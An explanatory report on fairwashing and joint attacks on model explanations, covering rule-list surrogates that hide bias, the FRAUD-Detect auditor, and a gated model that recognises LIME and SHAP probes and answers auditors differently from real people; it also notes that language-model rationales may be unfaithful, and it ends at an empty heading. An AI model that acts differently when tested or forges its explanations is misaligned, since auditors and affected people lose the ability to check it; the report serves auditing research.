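# Fairwashing and joint attacks: forging a model's explanation, or its output and explanation together

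## Outputs, explanations and the ways to attack them

An AI system that screens loan applications, reads medical scans or detects malicious software gives an output for each input: a label, a score, an approval or a refusal. Many also give an explanation, the reason shown for that output, as feature scores, a heat map, a set of rules or a written rationale. In fairwashing, the provider (the party that runs the model and supplies its explanations) keeps a biased model's outputs but gives explanations, or answers to an auditor, that make the model look fair. In a joint attack, someone changes the output and also controls the explanation shown with it, so that a wrong output looks sound.

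An auditor is an outside party that checks the model, usually by sending it queries. Auditors, customers and staff rely on explanations because they cannot follow the arithmetic inside a large model. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), says that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities. It cites guidance for insurance supervisors under which an insurer might deploy a complex model only together with explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME. It also lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations among the limits of such tools.

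### How a system explains an output after the fact

Anyone can read a short decision tree from top to bottom, but a deep neural network needs a separate explanation. Engineers therefore run a post-hoc explanation method, which takes a trained model and one input and produces a reason for the output.

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. One simple version uses the gradient, $\nabla_x f(x)$, which measures how much the output of model $f$ changes when each feature of the input $x$ changes slightly. For an image, the features are pixels, and colouring each pixel by its score makes a heat map. The gradient measures sensitivity and only loosely measures relevance, as Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) point out in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*. Later methods are designed to fix this weakness.

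*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME makes many variants of the input by removing words or greying out patches, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, with the variants closest to the original counting most. The weights of the linear model are the explanation.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and each feature's score is its average effect on the output when it is added to different sets of the other features. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) write the defining property, that the scores add up to the output, as $f(x)=\sum_i g(f,x)_i$, where $g(f,x)_i$ is the score of feature $i$. In practice,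 the scores usually add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the model's average output.

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model, often a list of rules or a small decision tree, that imitates a complex model and serves as its explanation. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model it explains. A surrogate with 95% fidelity gives a different output in one case out of twenty, and even when the outputs match, the two models may have computed them differently.

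Language models can write explanations for their answers, either before or after giving them. Because the same model produces both the explanation and the answer, the explanation looks like a record of the decision. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, cautions that such reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful to the process that produced the answer.

### Why the two can come apart

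The model computes the output, and a separate method then computes the explanation, such as a slope or a linear fit, from the model and the input. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on explanations, call the two "fully disjoint components". Engineers like this separation because they can improve either part alone, but it also lets an attacker attack just one of them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, argue that a heat map describes only part of a model's behaviour, and that an attacker can exploit what it leaves out. They call this incompleteness the prediction-interpretation gap. To test the idea, they picked a class and a heat map at random for a given image, then searched for a slightly altered image that would produce both. If such images exist, an attacker can steer the model's output and its explanation separately.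 They concluded that the gap is one root cause of this vulnerability.

Written rationales can also be only loosely connected to a model's answers, even without an attacker. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected 71 pairs of responses in which the same language model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with matching answers, and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning shifted reliably with its answer. The evidence is limited for some models (three pairs for one, six for another), and similarity of wording is a rough measure of similarity of reasoning.

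A single output rarely has only one correct explanation. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) took one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset and ran several programs that produce counterfactual explanations, meaning changes to the application that would have turned the refusal into an approval. One program changed only the bank account entry, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including sex. A provider who would rather not mention sex can pick a different program and still give the applicant a technically correct explanation.

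### Three points of attack

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attackers by what they can change. An attacker with access to the input alters the application, image or file before it reaches the system, usually within a limit on how far it may differ from the original. This attacker may be a customer or anyone else who can submit an input.

An attacker who targets the model changes its learned weights or replaces it outright. The resulting model still has to pass the tests that buyers run before using it, so the attacker must keep its accuracy close to the original's or make it agree with the original in nearly all cases. One such attack is a backdoor, a behaviour that is trained into the model and appears only when the input carries a hidden mark called the trigger. Whoever uses the backdoor must also be able to change the input to add the trigger.

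An attacker is in the strongest position when they control the whole system, as the provider normally does. The provider can take the output from one model and the explanation from another. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that it is then easy to match the original outputs perfectly, since the original model still produces them. They classify fairwashing as this kind of attack, but it can also be done by changing only the model. Noppel and colleagues describe earlier work by Dimanov and colleagues, who retrained models so that features such as sex and race received low scores while the outputs stayed nearly the same.

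### The grid and its objectives

An attacker's goals are separate from what the attacker can manipulate. Noppel and Wressnegger classify these goals by whether the attack changes or preserves the output, and whether it changes or preserves the explanation. The table gives their name for each combination and, in brackets, the term used in the rest of this report.

| | Explanation preserved | Explanation altered |
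|---|---|---|
| Output preserved | No attack | Prediction-preserving attack (fairwashing, if there is a bias to hide) |
| Output altered | Explanation-preserving attack (disguising joint attack) | Dual attack (redirecting joint attack) |

An ordinary attack on the output alone falls outside the grid, because its author ignores the explanation.

In each of the three attacks, the attacker tries to minimize the sum of two terms, one for the output and one for the explanation. Here $x$ is the clean input, $\tilde{x}$ is the input the system receives, $S$ is the honest system and $\tilde{S}$ is the attacked one. The subscript $F$ marks the output and $h$ the explanation. An attacker who changes only the input leaves $\tilde{S}=S$, and one who changes only the system leaves $\tilde{x}=x$.

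To preserve the output and alter the explanation, the attacker minimises

$$L_{CE}\big(\tilde{S}_F(\tilde{x}),\,y\big)+att_h\big(\tilde{S}_h(\tilde{x}),\,r\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the system gives less probability to the output $y$ that the attacker wants to keep. If $y$ is a refusal and the system gives it a probability of 0.8, the penalty is $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The second term measures how far the explanation is from what the attacker wants, here a chosen explanation $r$.

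To alter the output and preserve the explanation, the attacker minimises

$$att_F\big(\tilde{S}_F(\tilde{x}),\,t\big)+d_E\big(S_h(x),\,\tilde{S}_h(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Now the first term falls as the system moves towards the wrong output $t$. The second term is the distance between the clean input's explanation and the displayed one, and it is zero when the two are identical.

To alter both, the attacker combines the two attack terms:

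$$att_F\big(\tilde{S}_F(\tilde{x}),\,t\big)+att_h\big(\tilde{S}_h(\tilde{x}),\,r\big).$$

The term $att_h$ depends on the type of attack. In a targeted attack, it is the distance to one fixed explanation. In an untargeted attack, it is one divided by the distance to the honest explanation, so any explanation far from the honest one will do. Semi-targeted attacks derive the goal from the honest explanation, for instance by inverting it so that the important features look unimportant.

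The two terms of a joint attack can pull against each other. In images, according to *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024), the changes that best flip the output tend to fall on the most informative parts of the picture, which are the parts an explanation method picks up most easily. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, prove something similar for series of measurements such as heart traces. Suppose an attacker shifts every one of $d$ values by a small amount $\varepsilon$ to force a new label, and wants the explanation to highlight only a short region $\Omega$. Under certain technical conditions, the expected attribution that lands outside $\Omega$ after one such step is at least

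$$c\,\varepsilon\,(d-|\Omega|)$$

for some positive constant $c$. The longer the series, the more the explanation smears out, and a smeared explanation looks odd to someone who expects a brief event on the trace. But the attack that Wang and colleagues built confines its changes to a few connected stretches, which largely avoids the smear. A diffuse explanation is therefore a mark of crude attacks, and a crisp one is no proof of a sound output.

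### What "altering both" means

Researchers disagree about how to classify an attack that changes a model's output but leaves its explanation unchanged. In Noppel and Wressnegger's grid, it is not a dual attack. Zhang and colleagues call their altered images "dual" and say they deceive the model and its explanation method at the same time, although the heat maps they show closely resemble those of the clean images. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists the attack under "prediction manipulation". *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* calls it a "joint attack".

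Most of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the explanation is being compared with. It is unchanged from the explanation of the clean input, but it is false as an explanation of the new output. Noppel and Wressnegger illustrate this with a label that changes from dog to cat. The question to be explained is then "Why is this cat?", but an unchanged heat map still explains the label dog.

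A joint attack is any attack that changes a model's output and also controls the explanation shown with it. A disguising joint attack shows the explanation the unattacked input would have had, while a redirecting joint attack, or red herring, shows a different one chosen to mislead. This distinction follows Noppel and colleagues, who call the two types "full disguise" and "red-herring" attacks. Researchers who study security classifiers call an attack on the explanation alone an I-attack and an attack on both the output and the explanation a CI-attack.

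### When preserving the output is fairwashing

Fairwashing hides a model's bias, but many attacks that forge the explanation and keep the output involve no bias. *eXIAA* (2025), for example, describes changes to photographs that disrupt the explanation without noticeably altering the picture or significantly altering the classification. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* presents one attack on LIME with three uses: making the explanations uninformative, hiding the decisive features of an unfair model, and showing a chosen explanation when a trigger is present. Only the second use is fairwashing.

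The cases also differ in motive. Goethals and colleagues imagine a carmaker that blames an accident on the driver when the vehicle's design was at fault, and a recruiter who tells a rejected candidate that knowing Python would have won an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course. Both choose the explanation for their own benefit, but they are not necessarily hiding discrimination. Their example of fairwashing is a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that double the income would have secured the loan. The explanation may well be true, but it is still fairwashing because the bank hides that belonging to the favoured group would also have secured the loan.

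### One loan application, four ways

A hypothetical bank's model weighs five features: debt, income, payment record, postcode and employer code. In this city, postcode closely tracks ethnic origin, so a heavy weight on it is a bias. The invented numbers below give each feature's percentage share of the output, and the last column adds up the differences from the honest explanation.

| Case | Debt | Income | Payment record | Postcode | Employer code | Distance |
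|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest refusal | 30 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Fairwashed refusal | 45 | 35 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 68 |
| Wrongful approval, disguising | 30 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrongful approval, redirecting | 10 | 15 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 110 |

If the loan is refused and the explanation is accurate, nobody is deceived. The applicant doesn't get the loan, but the explanation lists postcode as the largest factor, which gives them evidence and grounds for a complaint.

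The bank benefits from the fairwashed refusal. It refuses the same person for the same reasons, but shows a list in which postcode has little weight. This deceives the applicant, who loses the chance to contest the decision, and any auditor who relies on the list.

For the wrongful approvals, suppose a dishonest broker has found an employer code that makes the model approve an application. If the broker controlled only the output, the employer code might rise from 5 to 70 in the explanation, and a loan officer would know to check it. With a disguising explanation, it stays at 5, and the officer sees the same explanation that the untouched application would have had. The broker and the applicant gain, and the bank is deceived. The distance between the two explanations is zero, as it is for the honest refusal, so a check for changed explanations finds nothing, and a rule that explanations must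 stay stable even helps the broker. The bias is still visible, because this attacker has no reason to hide it.

A redirecting explanation benefits the same people and again deceives the bank. It now assigns 65 to the payment record, so an officer who finds that record clean has an ordinary reason to sign.

Whether disguise or a red herring suits the broker better depends on how the bank displays its scores. The table shows only the size of each share. If the scores also carried a sign, for or against the loan, the disguising explanation would list reasons for refusal beside an approval. Noppel and colleagues found the same problem with malware, where making a detector call a malicious program harmless achieves little if the explanation still highlights its malicious features. They judge disguise better for images and the red herring more practical for malware. A broker facing signed scores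 would also do better with a red herring.

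## Fair-looking rules for a biased recidivism or income model

The bank in the loan example hid its use of postcode by showing altered feature scores. A provider can also hide the bias of a whole model by publishing a short list of rules that looks fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and showed how to search for such rules.

In the fairwashing scenario, a company makes decisions about people with a black box, a model whose workings outsiders cannot see. Some of these people, the "suing group", complain and ask how the company decided. The company leaves its decisions unchanged and fits a surrogate model to the group's data, which it presents as the explanation. European law gives people a claim to an explanation but doesn't define a valid one, so the company doesn't have to show the most faithful surrogate it can find. It can look for one that agrees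 with the black box nearly as often but treats demographic groups more equally. This deceives the suing group and any auditor who judges the company by the surrogate's rules.

### Demographic parity and the search for a surrogate

The search needs a number for fairness. Aïvodji and colleagues use demographic parity, which holds when every group receives the favourable output at the same rate. Unfairness is the size of the departure from it:

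$$\text{unfairness}=\big|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\big|$$

Here $\hat y=1$ is the favourable output and $s$ marks the group. A lender that approves 50% of men and 30% of women has an unfairness, or parity gap, of 0.20. This measure does not account for whether the applicants would have repaid, so a gap is a reason to investigate but not proof of discrimination.

Their program, LaundryML, searches among rule lists. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that a reader works through from the top until one applies, with a default output at the end. LaundryML gives each list a score, and lower is better:

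$$(1-\beta)\,\text{misc}+\beta\,\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

The term misc is the share of people for whom the list and the black box disagree, which is one minus the fidelity. $K$ is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the list short. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts relative to fidelity. LaundryML produces dozens of good lists, and the provider picks the most convenient one.

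Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the lender, whose model approves 50 men and 30 women. The table compares three invented surrogates and leaves out the penalty for length.

| Surrogate | Men approved | Women approved | Unfairness | Fidelity | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest list | 49 | 29 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.185 |
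| Fairwashed list | 44 | 36 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.200 | 0.040 |

When fairness has little weight, the honest list scores best. At equal weights, the fairwashed list scores best because it loses five points of fidelity but removes more than half of the apparent gap. When fairness has nearly all the weight, an absurd rule that refuses everyone scores best because it treats men and women identically. The lender still approves 50 men and 30 women whichever list it shows.

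### What the 2019 search found

Aïvodji and colleagues ran LaundryML on two standard datasets. Adult Income describes 32,561 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS, which shares its name with a commercial risk score, contains records of 6,167 offenders in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. The black boxes were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The sensitive attribute was gender for Adult Income and race for COMPAS.

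The researchers chose the rule list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the black box's unfairness. On Adult Income, the apparent gap fell from 0.13 to 0.058 at a fidelity of 90.8%. On COMPAS, it fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%, so the rules disagreed with the black box for about one person in four. An auditor who asked for the fidelity would have good reason to reject the COMPAS list but would probably accept the Adult Income list.

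They also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence, on the black boxes and the chosen rule lists. Gender dropped from second place in the black box to last in the rule list on Adult Income, and race dropped from fifth to thirteenth on COMPAS. An auditor who runs such a tool on the published rules therefore gets a reassuring result that doesn't describe the black box.

A company can also answer complaints one at a time. LaundryML then fits a list to the complainant's neighbourhood, the people most similar to them, and the list has to match the black box only on the complainant's output. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women in Adult Income and 285 Black defendants in COMPAS, all of whom had received the unfavourable output. With fairness weighted most heavily, they found a list with zero unfairness for every woman, and a list at most half as unfair as the black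 box for every defendant. An explanation for one person is much easier to fairwash than one that must fit a whole group, because a rule that gives everyone in the neighbourhood the unfavourable output would match the complainant's output and have a parity gap of zero.

### New people and new models

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested whether rules tailored to one suing group fail on other people or stop fitting once the provider updates its model, as an auditor might hope. They restated the search as finding the highest-fidelity surrogate among those whose unfairness stays below a chosen limit. They added two datasets, on bank marketing and credit card defaults, and tried four kinds of black box, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness.

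A logistic regression surrogate (a weighted sum of the features) could halve the apparent unfairness and still keep fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on the marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on the credit card data. The credit card result matters least because the black boxes there had parity gaps of only about 0.03.

They then checked the surrogates on people the provider had never seen, a sixth of each dataset. Fidelity and unfairness were close to those in the suing group. An auditor who collected a second group and looked for a drop in fidelity would catch only a few fairwashed surrogates. A company can also reuse the rules it wrote to answer one complaint to justify later decisions.

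To test transfer, the researchers fitted a surrogate to one black box and compared it with the three others. One surrogate on Adult Income matched a neural network's output for 95% of people and the other three models' outputs for 94%, 95% and 93%. High-fidelity transfer was common but did not occur in every combination. Models trained for the same task tend to give most people the same output, so a surrogate that matches one will usually match the rest.

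Fairwashing works because many different surrogates fit a black box about equally well. Researchers call these surrogates a Rashomon set. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest fixing a level of fidelity and computing the lowest and highest unfairness possible for a surrogate at that level. A wide range gives a dishonest provider more scope to choose a surrogate that looks fair, and they found a wider range on Adult Income than on COMPAS. The calculation measures the scope for fairwashing but doesn't show whether a particular provider has done it.

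Decision-making models that are about equally accurate can also differ in fairness. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows in theory that deliberately searching among them finds a much fairer model than picking one at random. A provider able to find a fair-looking surrogate could often have looked for a fairer model instead.

### Whether the rules raise trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. They asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most clearly wanted to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and left out earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

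Next, 41 of the students saw either the model or one of three rule-based explanations of it, and each said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender appear | Jail terms and missed court dates appear | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Both kinds of fact | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
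| Neither kind | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Only the approved facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity was nearly the same for all three explanations, so it cannot explain the difference. The students' written reasons also focused mainly on whether race and gender appeared. Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but an increase from one in ten to seven or more in ten is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers had warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

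The remaining six students could question the system interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. This suggests that interactive explanations may help, but six people are too few to establish them as a remedy.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. If a model decides by a forbidden feature that always has the same value as a permitted one, a rule that uses the permitted feature matches the model's output for every person without mentioning the forbidden feature.

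*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports an experiment that raised trust in a model using only accurate information. The model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The 83 participants in the final sample each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw a candidate's profile, the model's output and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. Those profiles listed real exam results instead of the model's outputs, which helped hide that the model failed every Black man.

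People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and they trusted it more than the first group did. The effect on perceived fairness was weaker. The group that saw the least rated the model lowest on racial fairness, but the groups' ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly. No participant worked out the full rule.

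*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested five common ways of displaying an explanation on 818 non-experts. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mostly because they noticed the bias. Making the model fairer raised trust. Redesigning the display so that people noticed less of the bias also raised trust, but by less than half as much. A provider that explains a biased model honestly can therefore end up less trusted than one that fairwashes it.

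### Why a fairer surrogate must disagree with the model

Two models that give every person the same output have the same approval rate in every group, and so the same parity gap. A surrogate with a smaller gap than the black box must therefore disagree with it about somebody. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact relation between the disagreement and the gaps. For each group, it averages the surrogate's output minus the black box's, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The difference between the two groups' averages equals the surrogate's parity gap minus the black box's. The lender's fairwashed list approves six fewer of every hundred men and six more of every hundred women than the black box does, so the gap changes by $-0.06-0.06=-0.12$, from 0.20 to 0.08.

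The number of disagreements also has a floor. Changing the output for one person moves that person's group rate by one divided by the size of the group, so the cheapest changes are in the smaller group. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proves the matching result for a provider who falsifies its answers to an auditor. To bring a true gap $d$ below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the provider must flip at least

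$$(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group. For the lender, the floor is $0.12\times100=12$ people out of 200, which caps the fidelity of such a list at 94%. If 1,000 men and 100 women had applied with the same approval rates, 12 changes would still be enough, and fidelity could reach 98.9%. The smaller the minority, the less fidelity a provider has to give up.

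In the 2019 results, the smaller group is at most half of the people, so this floor is at most 3.6% disagreement for the fall in unfairness on Adult Income and at most 4.5% for the fall on COMPAS. The published lists disagreed on 9.2% and 25.2%. Most of the lost fidelity was therefore not needed to shrink the gap, and a more flexible surrogate could in principle have hidden the same bias with fewer errors.

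None of this applies to a surrogate that keeps the parity gap and only avoids mentioning race. The explanation in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof has perfect fidelity, so an auditor would find no disagreements between it and the model.

### FRAUD-Detect

Aïvodji and colleagues guessed in 2021 that fairwashed surrogates might have low fidelity in particular subgroups. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, developed a related idea into a detector called FRAUD-Detect. People who complain supply their own data and the decisions they received. The auditor runs the provider's surrogate on the same data and compares its outputs with those decisions, without querying the black box.

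Comparing plain fidelity between groups is not enough to detect fairwashing. The lender's fairwashed list agrees with its model on 90 of the 100 men and 90 of the 100 women, but the disagreements go in opposite directions for the two groups. The table continues the invented example and sorts the disagreements by what the lender decided.

| List | Group | Approvals that the list keeps | Refusals that the list turns into approvals |
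|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Men | 47 of 50 (94%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Honest | Women | 27 of 30 (90%) | 2 of 70 (3%) |
| Fairwashed | Men | 42 of 50 (84%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Fairwashed | Women | 28 of 30 (93%) | 8 of 70 (11%) |

FRAUD-Detect collects these two rates and their complements in a list of four numbers for each group, $C_0$ and $C_1$. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

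$$C_{KL}=\sum_{k=1}^{4} C_{0,k}\,\ln\frac{C_{0,k}}{C_{1,k}}$$

The result is zero when the groups have identical rates, and the auditor flags the surrogate if the result exceeds a threshold. With women as group 0, the result is 0.014 for the honest list and 0.089 for the fairwashed list, about six times as high.

### What the impossibility result proves

Shamsabadi and colleagues also prove that fairwashing in a broad sense is hard to avoid. Let $T$ be the share of approvals that a surrogate keeps and $F$ the share of refusals that it turns into approvals. If both rates are the same in the two groups, their equation reduces to

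$$\Delta_I=\Delta_B\,(T-F),$$

where $\Delta_B$ is the black box's parity gap and $\Delta_I$ is the surrogate's. For any imperfect surrogate, $T-F$ is less than one. With $T=0.95$ and $F=0.05$, a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.18. A surrogate that makes its mistakes evenly therefore understates the bias even when nobody intends it to. The authors conclude that only a fair black box removes the risk altogether.

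That conclusion goes somewhat further than the calculation supports. Uneven mistakes can cancel the shrinkage, as they do in the lender's honest list, which has the full gap of 0.20 at a fidelity of 95%. Deliberate fairwashing may also still be detectable, because a provider who wants a much smaller gap must either make mistakes at different rates in the two groups, which raises the divergence, or make many more mistakes in both. To reduce the gap from 0.20 to 0.08 with identical rates, the lender would need $T-F=0.4$, which would limit its fidelity to 76%. An auditor should therefore check both fidelity and divergence, because a provider can improve either one at the expense of the other.

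### How well the detector works

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on Adult Income, COMPAS and the bank marketing data. The divergence generally rose as the fairwashing became stronger. On COMPAS, with decision trees used to explain a random forest, halving the apparent gap quadrupled the divergence. The signal was much weaker on the marketing data. With decision trees used to explain one of the black boxes, the average divergence was 0.035 under mild fairwashing and 0.034 under strong fairwashing, so no threshold could have separated the two.

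The researchers then assumed that the provider knows about the test and its threshold, and searches for a surrogate with the smallest parity gap that will pass. One COMPAS model had a true gap of 0.214. With the threshold at 0.2, a surrogate with no gap could pass, but with the threshold at 0.1, the smallest gap that could pass was 0.107.

Shamsabadi and colleagues call the detector robust on this evidence, but its robustness depends heavily on the threshold. Even under the stricter setting, the provider can hide half of the bias. That setting would also flag many surrogates that only mildly fairwash the same model, since their divergence averaged about 0.10. On Adult Income, the simulated provider's search did not reach the smallest possible gap, so a more capable provider might find a smaller one.

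Surrogates built in good faith can also fail the test. Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity by subgroup for four popular explanation methods on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. Although nobody had manipulated the explanations, fidelity differed by up to 7% between subgroups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, traced such differences to the data and the model. In their simulations, the differences grew when the data shifted or relevant variables were missing, and more so for neural networks than for linear models. Neither study computed FRAUD-Detect's own divergence, but their findings make it risky to treat a difference between groups as proof of intent. A high divergence does justify asking the provider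 how it chose the surrogate and which others it rejected.

An auditor with the data for FRAUD-Detect can also run a simpler check by using each person's decision and group to calculate the black box's own parity gap (50 of 100 men against 30 of 100 women). The fair-looking rules then fool only people who never look at the decisions. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence about whether the provider manipulated the explanation on purpose. Comparing the black box's gap with the explanation's gap cannot settle this, because honest surrogates also shrink the gap. Both checks rely on data from people who complained, who are rarely a random sample of everyone the model was used on.

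### Replies from 2026

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, argues that fairwashing is a structural risk of every post-hoc explanation and that such explanations can never certify a model as fair. The proof about perfect fidelity supports the second claim. FRAUD-Detect can still help with the more modest goal of catching some dishonest providers.

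Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied providers who choose among several valid counterfactual explanations for the same refusal. They call a choice cherry-picked when the provider's own stated ranking puts another explanation first. In one example, a provider prefers explanations that change the fewest features, but the top one would reveal that gender mattered. After looking through the candidates, the provider announces a different, equally defensible ranking that puts an explanation without gender first.

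In their experiments, the auditor's ability to detect cherry-picking remained very limited, even with full access to the procedure. Ordinary choices of method and settings often changed the standard quality measures more than cherry-picking did. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. For rule lists, a regulator could fix the type of surrogate, the data and the selection rule before the provider sees any results. This would remove the choice among dozens of lists that LaundryML depends on.

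## A model that treats real people and test probes differently

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a provider can build a model that behaves well only when an auditor tests it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods look like good candidates for a standard explanation procedure because an auditor needs only query access to run them, but the provider still builds the model that answers those queries.

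In this scenario, a company wants to use a biased model for parole, bail or credit decisions. Customers and regulators can query the model, and they will probably reject it if they find it relies on race or gender. The auditor gets a false explanation despite generating it with untampered software, whereas a company that publishes a surrogate rule list writes the false explanation itself.

### Probes that resemble nobody

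LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs called probes. In the experiments by Slack and colleagues, LIME made probes by adding random noise to every feature, and SHAP replaced some of a person's values with values from a few typical records. Neither method checks that a probe describes a possible person, so one might combine an age of 19 with twenty years in the same job. When the researchers plotted COMPAS records and LIME probes in two dimensions, the probes were spread very differently from the real records.

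An ordinary classifier can therefore learn to tell the two apart. The company uses one as a gate in front of two models:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased model and $\psi$ is a harmless one that uses only a decoy, a feature unrelated to race or gender. Real people get the output of $f$, and probes get the output of $\psi$.

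LIME fits its linear model $g$ to the outputs on the probes, and the version of SHAP tested here does the same. Apart from a penalty for complexity, both minimise

$$\sum_{x'}\big[e(x')-g(x')\big]^2\,\pi_x(x'),$$

where $x'$ runs over the probes around a person $x$, and $\pi_x(x')$ is the weight of each probe. If the gate recognises every probe, each $e(x')$ in the sum equals $\psi(x')$, and $f$ drops out of the calculation. The explanation is then an accurate description of $\psi$, a model that decides nobody's case. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack. Afterwards race had a weight of 0 and the decoy had 0.42.

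### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested the construction on COMPAS, German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities, labelled by whether their violent crime rate is above the median). Their biased models used only the sensitive feature. The COMPAS model, for example, labelled every Black defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The decoy was a random feature added to the data, except in German Credit, where it was the share of income that goes towards the loan.

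The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first in the explanations of held-out cases when the harmless model used one decoy. The "before" figure follows from the design, because the biased models used no other feature. The last two columns show how often the gated model gave real cases the same output as the biased model.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | First before | First after, LIME | First after, SHAP | Same output, LIME version | Same output, SHAP version |
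|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 0% | 16% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 100% | At most 9% | 15% | 100% | 80% |

The attack on LIME was almost complete, and real cases still received the biased model's output. The attack on SHAP left one community in four without that output. It was also weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. With two decoys, SHAP still put the sensitive feature first in 33% of COMPAS cases and 29% of communities, although the researchers write in the introduction that the explanations flagged it in none of the test cases. Slack and colleagues attribute the two-decoy result to SHAP's adding-up rule, which tends to spread the scores over several features.

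SHAP probes also resemble real records more closely, so the gate makes more mistakes. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) rebuilt the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* and found that the gate correctly distinguished records from probes 99% of the time for LIME, but only 71% to 85% for SHAP.

Switching between LIME and SHAP helped the auditor, but changing either method's settings did not. A model built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, while models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor should therefore run both. *SHLIME* (2025) re-runs the COMPAS experiment and tries combining the two methods.

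Anyone who sorted the COMPAS model's real decisions by race would see the bias at once, as they would with the fair-looking rule lists. A real provider would probably use a more subtly biased model, and these experiments do not show how well the gate would hide that bias.

### Data on a line

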